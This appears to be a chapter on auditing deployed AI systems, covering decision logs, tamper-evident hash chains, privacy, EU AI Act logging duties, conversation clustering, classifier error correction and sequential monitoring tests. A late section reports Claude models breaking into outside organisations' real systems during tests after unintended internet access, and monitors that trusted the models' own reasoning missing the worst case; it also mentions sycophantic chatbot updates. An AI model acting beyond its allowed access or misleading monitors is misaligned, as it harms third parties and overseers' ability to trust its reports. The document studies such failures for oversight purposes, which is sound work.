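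The deployer is usually the best keeper of the combined record, because it knows who was affected and eventually learns what happened to them. It will need to secure access to its suppliers' logs by contract before launch, since a supplier has little reason to offer access after an accident.

### Joining outcomes to old entries

Rao and colleagues quote a warning from Dolin and colleagues that the true outcomes needed to check a deployed system are often late, costly or unavailable. For example, a borrower may default two years after a model approved the loan.

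The bank gives each decision an identifier and copies it into the loan account when the account opens, so it can later link the loan's outcome to the decision. Without that copy, the bank has to match people by name and date of birth. Borrowers who have married and changed their name may then drop out of the data, and they may differ from the borrowers who remain.

The bank should add the outcome as a new entry that points to the original entry, rather than overwriting the original. The new entry needs the date of the default and the date the bank learned of it. Otherwise a later assessor can't tell whether the bank ignored the default or didn't yet know about it.

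A blank outcome can mean that the borrower has not defaulted so far, that the bank lost track of the borrower, or that the bank refused the loan and will never know whether the applicant would have repaid it. These cases need different labels. If the bank treats every blank as a loan repaid, its model will look better than it is.

Outcomes also take time to appear, so comparing loans of different ages can be misleading. Suppose version 4.1 of the model approved 5,000 loans that are now two years old, and version 4.2 approved 5,000 that are now one year old. So far, 200 of the older loans (4%) and 100 of the newer ones (2%) have defaulted. The new version is no better when the loans are compared at the same age, because only 90 of the older loans had defaulted when they were one year old.

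### Version history

The bank can make this comparison only if each entry includes the version that produced it. The time of a complaint does not reliably identify the version. While OpenAI was rolling back its sycophantic GPT-4o update, two people who asked ChatGPT the same question in the same minute may have reached different versions.

The recorded version also has to cover more than the model. The bank might keep model 4.2 but raise its cut-off from 10% to 15%, which would approve more applicants without changing any scores. The travel firm might change its agent's behaviour by adding one sentence to the standing instructions, and a new set of reference documents or a new tool can change behaviour just as much. A deployer that requests a hosted model by a general name may get a newer version whenever the supplier switches, so it should log the exact version used.

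Changes outside the system also belong in the history. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrical engineering association VDE, notes that a draft European logging standard distinguishes changes in internal factors, such as sensor values or performance, from changes in external ones, such as the users or the environment. If the bank starts advertising to students in the same week it updates its model, an assessor will need both dates.

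Keeping the old version in working order is worth some expense, because the bank can then run last year's model on this year's applicants and count how many decisions would have differed, which it couldn't do with only a written description of the model.

### Making alterations visible

The organisation that keeps the log may also have the most to lose from it. A hash chain lets outsiders check whether anyone has changed an old entry. It uses a hash function, *H*, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same data always give the same string, a small change to the data gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data that share a string.

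Each new entry, *r*(*t*), gets a hash that also depends on the previous hash:

*h*(*t*) = *H*(*h*(*t*−1), *r*(*t*))

Suppose the bank's log has 1,000 entries, and somebody alters entry 400 to add a loan officer's review that never happened. Anyone who recalculates the hash of entry 400 will find that it differs from the stored one. The forger can replace the stored hash, but then the hash of entry 401 will no longer match, because the bank calculated it using the old hash of entry 400. Replacing that hash causes a mismatch in entry 402, and so on up to the last entry.

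A forger who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating all 601 hashes from entry 400 onward, which takes a computer less than a second and leaves the forged chain consistent. The bank must therefore give its latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor or regulator, before anyone has a motive to change the log. The recalculated *h*(1000) will not match the outsider's copy. The outsider stores only 32 bytes each time and learns nothing about the applicants from them.

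If the bank lodges a hash every night, a forger has at most a day to alter an entry undetected. The first hash that fails to match also shows the day of the altered entry.

A hash chain cannot reveal events that were never logged. If the software makes 10,000 decisions but fails to log 60 refusals, the chain of the other 9,940 will still pass verification. To find the gap, an assessor needs a separate count, such as the number of decision letters that a printing company sent out for the bank. The chain also cannot show whether an entry was accurate when it was logged, so an income that was entered incorrectly will pass the same check.

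Deletion causes a further difficulty, because nobody can recalculate a hash from an entry that no longer exists. The bank can solve this by chaining a hash of each entry in place of the entry itself:

*h*(*t*) = *H*(*h*(*t*−1), *H*(*s*(*t*), *r*(*t*)))

Here *s*(*t*) is a random number that the bank stores with the entry. When the bank deletes the entry and the random number, it keeps the inner hash, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. If the inner hash were computed without the random number, someone who knew most of a deleted entry could try every possible value for the rest until the hash matched.

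### Sampling and retention

According to CEN-CENELEC, logging can slow a system down and increase its footprint, so organisations have to weigh how much logging their oversight needs. One way to reduce this burden is to keep only a random sample of the logs.

Suppose the provider of the chatbot with 10 million uses a day keeps 1% of them. A fault that occurs 3,000 times a day will appear about 30 times in each day's sample, which is enough to notice it. A fault that occurs five times a day has only a 5% chance of appearing in that day's sample (1 − 0.99⁵). The chance that it appears at least once in 30 days of samples is 78%, but by then it has occurred 150 times.

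The provider can do better by keeping every conversation that led to a complaint, an error or a human intervention, plus 1% of the rest. It also has to record each entry's chance of being kept. Suppose there are 10,000 complaints a day, or 0.1% of uses. The log will contain those 10,000 and about 99,900 others, so complaints will make up 9% of it. To recover the true rate, an analyst counts each ordinary entry 100 times.

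For agents, the sample should consist of whole tasks. If the travel firm and its suppliers each kept a random 1% of individual steps, they would almost never have a complete trace. Instead, they can all apply the same rule to the task's identifier, such as keeping every task whose number ends in 00.

Complaints often arrive after the event, so a provider should wait before deciding which records to keep. It might store everything for 90 days and then delete some of it. It also needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as somebody opens an investigation.

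An organisation should keep the remaining entries until it has seen the outcomes and reviewed the model against them. If defaults take two years to appear and the bank reviews its model once a year, it needs most of its entries for at least three years. An organisation that sets its deletion date by the cost of storage may delete the inputs just before it learns the outcomes.

### Privacy and the cost of protecting it

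Logs detailed enough to help explain a system's behaviour also reveal more about people. The bank's log contains incomes and debts, and the trip agent's may include emails from colleagues who have never heard of the travel firm. Organisations protect this information in several ways, each of which limits what an assessor can later learn from the log.

| Protection | How it works | What the assessor loses |
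|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms | A code replaces the name, and the key is stored elsewhere | Little at first, but no outcome can be joined after the key is gone |
| Redaction | Software strips names, numbers and addresses from text | Details that might explain an output |
| Coarser values | An age band replaces a birth date, or a week replaces a time | The order of events, and differences within a band |
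| Aggregation | The organisation keeps counts and deletes the entries | Individual cases, and the chance to relabel them under a new definition |
| Random noise | The organisation adds a small random number to each published count | Effects in small groups |

Pseudonyms protect users' privacy less than they seem to. Rao and colleagues quote a caution from Chan and colleagues that timestamps and details of activity can help an outsider identify a user, even if the pseudonym reveals nothing. If a small town has only one dentist, a record of a refused loan application from a dentist there identifies the applicant without a name. The bank could store only "health professional", the region and the month, but then nobody could discover from the record that the refusals clustered on the afternoon when the payroll link failed.

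Redaction has a different weakness, which is that it can miss private content that doesn't include a name or phone number. Mireshghallah and colleagues, also quoted by NIST, studied conversations with chatbots and found that software for detecting personal data mostly missed the sensitive content in sexually explicit storytelling.

Noise distorts small counts the most. A random error of about five hardly affects a count of 4,000 but makes a count of four meaningless, so noise hides most of the evidence about small minorities.

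The conflict is sharpest when comparing groups, because an assessor cannot check a system for ethnic bias without knowing or estimating people's ethnicity. The European Union's AI Act allows organisations to use such data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. One condition is that they delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Deletion limits the damage from a leak, but it also prevents anyone from repeating the original comparison if the correction later turns out to have failed.

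For a credit model, pseudonyms with a separately held key are probably the best compromise, because the important inputs are a short list of numbers and the bank can delete free text early. A compromise is harder to find for chatbots, because the conversation itself is the evidence, and a provider that removes everything private from it may also remove the evidence of harm.

### The AI Act's logging duties

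The AI Act sets a legal minimum for logging in systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education and access to essential services. The logging duties remain in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, which includes the changes of July 2026. These duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

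Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The logs must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

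Six months of logs is short for many of the effects an assessor would look for. A woman rejected for a job may not learn for a year that the same software also rejected other women. The requirement that the retention period suit the system's purpose could justify keeping logs longer, but a provider that wants to delete them early can point to the six-month minimum. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. In the fifth year, an investigator might be able to read how the developers built a hiring tool but find no log entry for anyone it rejected.

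The words "under their control" leave another gap, because a log held by a third company may fall under neither duty. The Act partly closes this gap by requiring providers to agree in writing with their suppliers on the information and technical access the providers need. This requirement exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models.

Article 12 also leaves most of the record's contents open. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The fields are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An assessor could use these fields to study false matches, but not the faces the system should have matched but didn't.

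### Draft standards for AI logging

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that neither of the two forthcoming standards on logging was final in June 2026. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, had just gone out for comment.

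The international standard supplies the technical foundation, and the European one refers to it and connects it to the AI Act. The contents list of the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes retention, privacy and the "continual reassessment of events to log". The last item is welcome because it treats the choice of fields as something to revisit while the system runs.

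In VDE's summary of the 2025 international draft, a log would contain error codes and their severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks, escalations to a person, timestamps and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. A log like this would have recorded the trip agent's timeout and second payment. It would be much less useful for the bank, because a model produces no error message when it refuses a creditworthy applicant.

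The draft also doesn't require a fixed schema, and its data model is only an example. This makes the draft easier to apply to very different systems, but two companies could both comply and still produce logs that are hard to combine.

The process of writing these standards has drawn criticism. In late November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had raised the matter with the European Commission. People who may be affected by a high-risk system have an interest in greater transparency, because decisions about what to log will limit what they can later prove.

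## Searching the record for effects nobody listed in advance

An assessor who has defined a harm can search the running record for it and count the cases. A person or a classifier (software that sorts records into categories) checks each entry against the definition, and the share of entries that match is the harm's rate. The hospital can count late transfers this way.

In discovery, the assessor starts without a definition of the effect, groups similar entries, reads what each group has in common and looks for anything unexpected. For example, sorting the hospital's complaints file by subject would have brought together the letters about pain relief and shown that they concerned one ward. The number of letters is a poor guide to how many patients waited for pain relief, because most patients don't write letters.

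One person can sort a hospital's complaints, but reading one day's log of the chatbot with 10 million uses a day would take one person about 90 years of full-time work, at a minute per conversation.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a system called Clio that uses language models to do this sorting. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that works roughly as follows.

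1. **Extract features.** A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. The instructions tell the model to leave out private details. Ordinary code supplies other features, such as the number of turns.
2. **Embed.** Another model turns each short answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists, so we can treat each conversation as a point in space and measure how far apart any two are.
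3. **Cluster.** An algorithm called *k*-means places *k* centres among the points and assigns each point to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points and repeats both steps until little changes.
4. **Describe.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
5. **Suppress small clusters.** The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then checks the remaining summaries and removes any that contain private information.
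6. **Build a hierarchy.** Claude sorts the clusters into broader ones, so an analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down to thousands.

One user in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, asked for a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio put the request in a cluster about social media captions, which was part of a broader cluster about social media content, within a still broader one about digital marketing. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. At that rate, running it on a full day of our chatbot's conversations would cost about $4,900.

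The assessor still makes two choices that limit what the search can find. The first is the question in step 1. If it covers only the topic, a conversation in which the chatbot flatters a student about a bad essay will be grouped with other conversations about essays, and the flattery will not form its own cluster. The second is the number of clusters. The *k*-means algorithm assigns every point to a cluster, however unusual the point is, so with too few clusters an unusual conversation is placed in a broad one and becomes hard to find.

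### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues first checked the steps by hand. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The faulty summaries usually left out some of the topics in a long conversation. The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

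Tamkin and colleagues then tested the whole pipeline on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second invented set, which covered 18 kinds of harmful or unethical request, accuracy was 84%. They attribute the lower figure partly to overlap between the categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which affected both the analysis and the quality of the invented conversations.

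These are good results for a map of common topics. But each topic in the main test had nearly a thousand conversations, so the test is weak evidence about whether Clio would find a topic with only 20. The test also didn't measure how well Claude judges behaviour or emotion. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers not to cite the published accuracy figures to support clusters based on those judgements.

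### What Clio found

The most persuasive evidence for clustering is a group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier checking them one at a time would have correctly passed them all. Staff who investigated the cluster concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. Staff also used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic used Clio after launching a model that could operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections, when it expected problems but couldn't list them all.

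Anthropic does not suppress small clusters in these safety searches, and it lets a few authorised staff trace a cluster to the accounts behind it. The published findings come from the privacy-preserving version, which is therefore less able to find rare abuse.

Tamkin and colleagues also used clusters to look for mistakes in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. They had Claude score 500,000 conversations for how concerning each was, then compared the average score in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). The disagreements showed that the classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and conversations about the fighting abilities of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules also forbid.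 This comparison treated Claude's scores as the truth. Those scores ranked a set of 200 conversations much as human reviewers did (a rank correlation of 0.84), but the comparison could not reveal mistakes that Claude shared with the classifiers.

Clio's designers say it isn't suited to rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a pattern is absent. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 250,000 conversations will contain about 25 cases. Even if all 25 end up in the same cluster, a system with a minimum cluster size of 50 will drop that cluster or merge it with another before an analyst sees it.

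### Changes since 2024

By 2026 Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions, which Claude then answered for about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May. In early results that Anthropic published in August, the Stanford group found that over half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves.

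The pilot showed that when researchers use a model to answer questions about conversations they may not read, a badly worded question produces misleading categories that they can't easily detect. The outside groups therefore tried their questions on WildChat first, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked there still failed on Claude's traffic, because people use the two services for different things. Anthropic withheld the results of one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had skewed the model's answers.

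The same appendix lists reasons why clusters exaggerate harm. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation without allowing "nothing" as an answer, Claude will name a fault every time. The prompt for writing the summaries slightly favours clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude's own habits add to this, so a correct answer given without hedging may be labelled "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic now recommends measuring how common something is with a classifier that has fixed categories, and using clusters to learn what each category contains. This is sound advice for any assessor, but it makes the classifier's errors matter much more.

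Privacy has also become more contentious. In the original tests, an automated checker found private information in about 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of their summaries and none of the final cluster summaries. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio and found that an outsider could sometimes learn private facts about a user from the published summaries. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described further protections. It also commissioned an audit by a team at Imperial College London, who could not identify any user in the pilot's data. Anthropic considers the kind of interference the researchers tested possible but impractical. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an adversary, and that layers of informal protection will not be enough without formal privacy guarantees, which a rival system called Urania provides.

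Anthropic plans to require many more users per cluster in future studies. This should protect people better, but it will also hide more of the rare effects that the search is meant to find.

### Why an accurate classifier misleads when harm is rare

After using clusters to define a harm, an assessor may want to estimate how often it occurs. A classifier used for this can miss harmful conversations or flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones it doesn't flag. Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity is run on a million conversations, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful.

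| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 5,895 conversations, but only 900 of them (15%) are harmful. An assessor who reported the flagged share as the rate of harm would give 0.59%, almost six times the true rate. The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 200, but these errors outnumber the correct flags because there are 999 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

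If the assessor knows both error rates, the true rate can be recovered. Let *π* be the true rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The flagged rate *p* is made up of harmful conversations correctly flagged and harmless ones wrongly flagged:

*p* = *sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*)

Solving for *π* gives

*π* = (*p* + *c* − 1)/(*s* + *c* − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000895/0.895 = 0.001, or 0.1%, which matches the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' output.

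The correction can be large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model searched 2,977 British police incident logs for signs that somebody involved was vulnerable. It labeled 12.8% of them as showing evidence of substance misuse. Human reviewers then checked a sample of its labels, and a correction based on their findings lowered the estimate to 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 3.7% to 6.5%.

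### When the error rates are uncertain

The formula gives an accurate rate only if the error rates put into it are accurate. Suppose our assessor believes the specificity is 99.4% when it is really 99.5%. The corrected rate would then be −0.01%, which is impossible. If the assessor believed it was 99.6%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, about twice the true rate. A mistake about sensitivity changes the result far less here. Believing it was 80% instead of 90% would give 0.11%.

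To measure specificity, the assessor has people confirm that a set of conversations is harmless and counts how many the classifier flags. If it flags 10 out of 2,000, the estimated specificity is 99.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 99.2% to 99.8%. Putting both ends of that interval into the formula gives a rate of harm between a value below zero and 0.43%. The assessor would need about 95,000 confirmed harmless conversations to estimate the true rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points.

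*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for online platforms. It assigns most of its checking effort to harmless items, because most of the uncertainty is about false alarms when violations are rare. It adds that test items chosen for convenience can give the wrong error rates. If the riskiest posts are also the hardest to judge, a classifier will do worse on them than on the test items, and the correction for its errors will be wrong.

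An assessor should include this uncertainty in the published interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, does this by redrawing the sample of papers and both error rates 10,000 times, applying the formula each time and reporting the spread of the results. Its classifier wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs of review comments, a false alarm rate of 3.2%, so the study sets any corrected estimate to zero when the flagged rate is lower than that.

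A flag rate of zero does not show that there were no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checked the work of transaction agents and recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one batch the model flagged nothing, and no formula can estimate the number of failures from zero flags.

One easier way to reduce the problem is to have people read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If they judge 61 of 400 to be harmful, then about 900 of the 5,895 flagged conversations are harmful, give or take 200. This estimate doesn't require measuring the classifier's specificity. The assessor still has to allow for the harmful conversations the classifier missed, which are hard to find because only about one in 10,000 unflagged conversations is harmful.

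Another way is to filter the records before classifying them. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) counts crashes involving pregnant women in police reports, where the true rate is close to one in a thousand. It applies the correction only to reports that an initial search picked out, among which real cases are far more common. In our example, suppose a keyword search keeps 5,000 conversations, including 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The same classifier would then flag 855 harmful conversations and only about 20 harmless ones, so 98% of its flags would be right. However, the search would miss 50 harmful conversations, and the classifier may be less accurate on the remaining conversations, because harmless ones that contain alarming words are the easiest to mistake for harmful ones.

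### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) gives the main published figures on mental health emergencies in chatbot use, which come from the company's own classifiers.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
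| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Some people appear in more than one row.

OpenAI compares the measurement to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The announcement doesn't give the measurement's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't correct the figures for errors. If 0.07% is the unadjusted share of users flagged and the specificity is 99.96%, false alarms make up 0.04 percentage points and the true rate is around 0.03%. If the measurement also misses many real cases, the true rate is higher than that. The figures are good enough to show that a provider of this size must plan for such users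 every day, but too uncertain to compare one year with another, particularly since OpenAI expects to keep revising its definitions.

These figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT made ill, because some people in any large population are in crisis and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. OpenAI makes a narrower claim about its own effect. It estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the share of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in difficult conversations about mental health, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. Those standards are open to argument, since clinicians who rated whether responses were desirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

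### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

A later study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), published much more of its method. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The paper calls this disempowerment.

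A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of disempowerment and on four conditions that might make it more likely, such as a user's vulnerability. It then summarised the behaviour it had found, and the researchers clustered the summaries as in Clio. They used the grades to calculate how often each kind of disempowerment occurred, and the clusters to see what behaviour it involved.

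Of the three kinds of severe potential, distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. In these conversations Claude might, for example, confirm a user's delusion of being followed. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. The overall rate would therefore fall if many more programmers joined the service, even if no one became safer.

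"Potential" here means risk. To find actual harm, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of it within the conversation, such as a user who came back and expressed regret for sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and of actions against the user's own values in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%). They think both figures are probably underestimates. Many people never return to report what happened, and most of those who had acted on a false belief still held it.

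An underestimate is plausible but unproven, because the errors run in both directions. The intervals cover only sampling error, not the classifier's mistakes. Over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but that standard is loose for a rare top grade. If 6,000 conversations were truly moderate and 1,000 truly severe, grading a tenth of the moderate ones a level too high would add 600 to the severe count, and every grade would still be within one level. In the other direction, the screening model missed slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations, which lowers the count.

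Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits OpenAI's experience with its flattering GPT-4o update. Their share of rated conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why, because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

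### Searching 481 million transcripts for a handful of events

Sometimes the target is so rare that neither clustering nor sampling is useful. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. The tests mostly took place before release and were not ordinary use, but any assessor can learn from the search through the records.

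Anthropic began with about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. An AI agent that helped assemble this set had overlooked some transcripts that belonged in it. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had already conceded in its July report that it and the partner that built the tests could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

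The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. According to an assessment Anthropic published in September, a first scan for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The four incidents comprised seven test runs, or one transcript in 69 million. A random 1% sample of the transcripts would have had only a 7% chance of including any of them. The broad first scan made sense because a model must reach an outside system to break into it, so every case should show signs of access. The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but still compatible, at the 95% level, with a search that finds only about half of such events (0.47⁴ is about 0.05). Anthropic also knew what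 the four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

The events were harder to judge than to find. In July Anthropic had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. For the September assessment, its researchers also questioned copies of the models partway through the transcripts, examined their internal activity, and reran parts of the transcripts with the evidence changed to see whether the behaviour changed. They concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own account.

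The same problem affects automated reading. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, those that relied on the models' reasoning missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. An agent's trace includes the agent's own explanation of its actions, and a classifier that accepts this explanation will repeat any errors in it. Anthropic relied heavily on language models to grade the evidence, and it has more confidence in comparisons between versions of a transcript than in any single rate. That is reasonable, because if a grader is too strict by the same amount on both versions, the error distorts the difference between their rates less than it distorts the rates themselves.

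### People and effects missing from the logs

All these methods search what a provider has recorded. If Claude tells a woman that her partner is manipulative and she leaves him, the log contains her account but no entry for him, and he may never have used Claude. Sharma and colleagues found that judgments about people in users' lives were among the most common targets of potential distortion, so there could be many people like the partner, but a search of conversations can't measure what happened to them.

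Most effects on users also happen outside their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues point out that Clio doesn't cover what people do afterwards. A student may copy out an essay, or an investor may follow bad advice and lose money a year later. Somebody may also split a harmful project among several companies' chatbots so that each provider sees only an innocent-looking piece. The published studies leave out some users even within one company. The Clio paper, the disempowerment study and the 2026 pilot all cover consumer accounts, so they contain little or nothing about businesses that use Claude to answer their own customers.

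Assessors can also miss harm to users who have left, some of whom may have left because of it. Suppose a chatbot has a million users in January, and 50,000 of them receive advice that damages them. By February, 40% of those users have left, compared with 10% of the others. Of the original users, 885,000 remain, including 30,000 who were harmed. An assessor who studies only the remaining users will find that 3.4% were harmed, when the true figure is 5%. If more of the harmed users had left, the assessor would underestimate the harm by even more.

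A provider can limit this error by following everyone who was active in January, whether or not they came back, and by asking a random sample of those who left what happened to them. Tamkin and colleagues recommend combining Clio with surveys and qualitative research for similar reasons. The partner isn't on any list of users, so finding him means starting elsewhere, such as with a relationship counsellor's clients or a survey of the general public.

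## Telling a real change from noise as data arrive

A measured rate of harm varies from day to day even when the system has not changed. Suppose the hospital tolerates a 1% rate of missed patients, meaning unflagged patients who then got worse. Reviewers check a random sample of unflagged patients each day, and an analyst tests that day's results against the 1% limit at the usual 5% significance level. Even when nothing is wrong, the test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm each day. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

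Pooling all the data since launch and retesting the total every day still produces too many false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated 1,000 streams of data in which nothing changed and recalculated an ordinary confidence bound as new observations arrived. The bound was supposed to fail at most 10% of the time. It stayed within that limit when they checked once, but with repeated checks the share of streams with a false alarm soon passed 10%. In a similar simulation in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), an invalid test with a nominal error rate of 5% gave false alarms 22.5% of the time.

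The analyst could divide the 5% false-alarm rate equally among 30 daily tests, allowing about 0.17% for each. This keeps false alarms down, but Podkopaev and Ramdas show that it makes real changes harder to detect, because the correction doesn't account for how much data successive tests share.

### The cumulative-sum chart

Factories have dealt with this problem since the 1950s using the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. Let *x*(*t*) be 1 if case *t* is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The chart tracks a running sum:

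*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t*−1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*)

The analyst sets *k* between the tolerated rate and the rate worth detecting. The best value for telling 1% from 2% is about 0.0144. A harmful case then raises the sum by almost 1 and a harmless case lowers it by 0.0144, so about 68 harmless cases cancel one harmful case. The sum keeps falling back to zero at a rate of 1%, when there are 99 harmless cases for every harmful one, but climbs at 2%, when there are only 49. The analyst raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, such as 4.

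Because the sum can't go below zero, a long run of good results doesn't delay the detection of a later problem. But a chart that runs long enough is certain to give a false alarm, so analysts describe it by the average time between false alarms.

### Betting against the system

A newer family of tests limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often the analyst looks. Statisticians call these tests anytime-valid. Imagine a gambler who suspects that the harm rate is above the tolerated rate, *p*0. She starts with $1 and bets on every case the reviewers check. After *t* cases her wealth is

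*E*(*t*) = ∏(1 + *λ*(*x*(*i*) − *p*0))

where the product runs over all the cases so far and *λ* is the size of her bet. The analyst raises an alarm when *E*(*t*) ≥ 1/*α*, which is $20 if *α* is 0.05.

If the true rate is exactly *p*0, the game is fair, so her average wealth stays at $1 even if she plans to stop when she reaches $20. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%, because a higher chance would raise her average wealth above 0.05 × $20 = $1. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, also holds if the true rate is below *p*0, because the odds are then against her.

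With a tolerated rate of 1% and a *λ* of about 1.01, each harmful case doubles her money and each harmless case costs her about 1% of it. If the true rate is 2%, the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln 0.9899 ≈ 0.0039

per case. She needs ln 20, or about 3.0, so the alarm comes after roughly 765 checked cases on average. It takes slightly longer in practice, because the last doubling usually carries her past $20.

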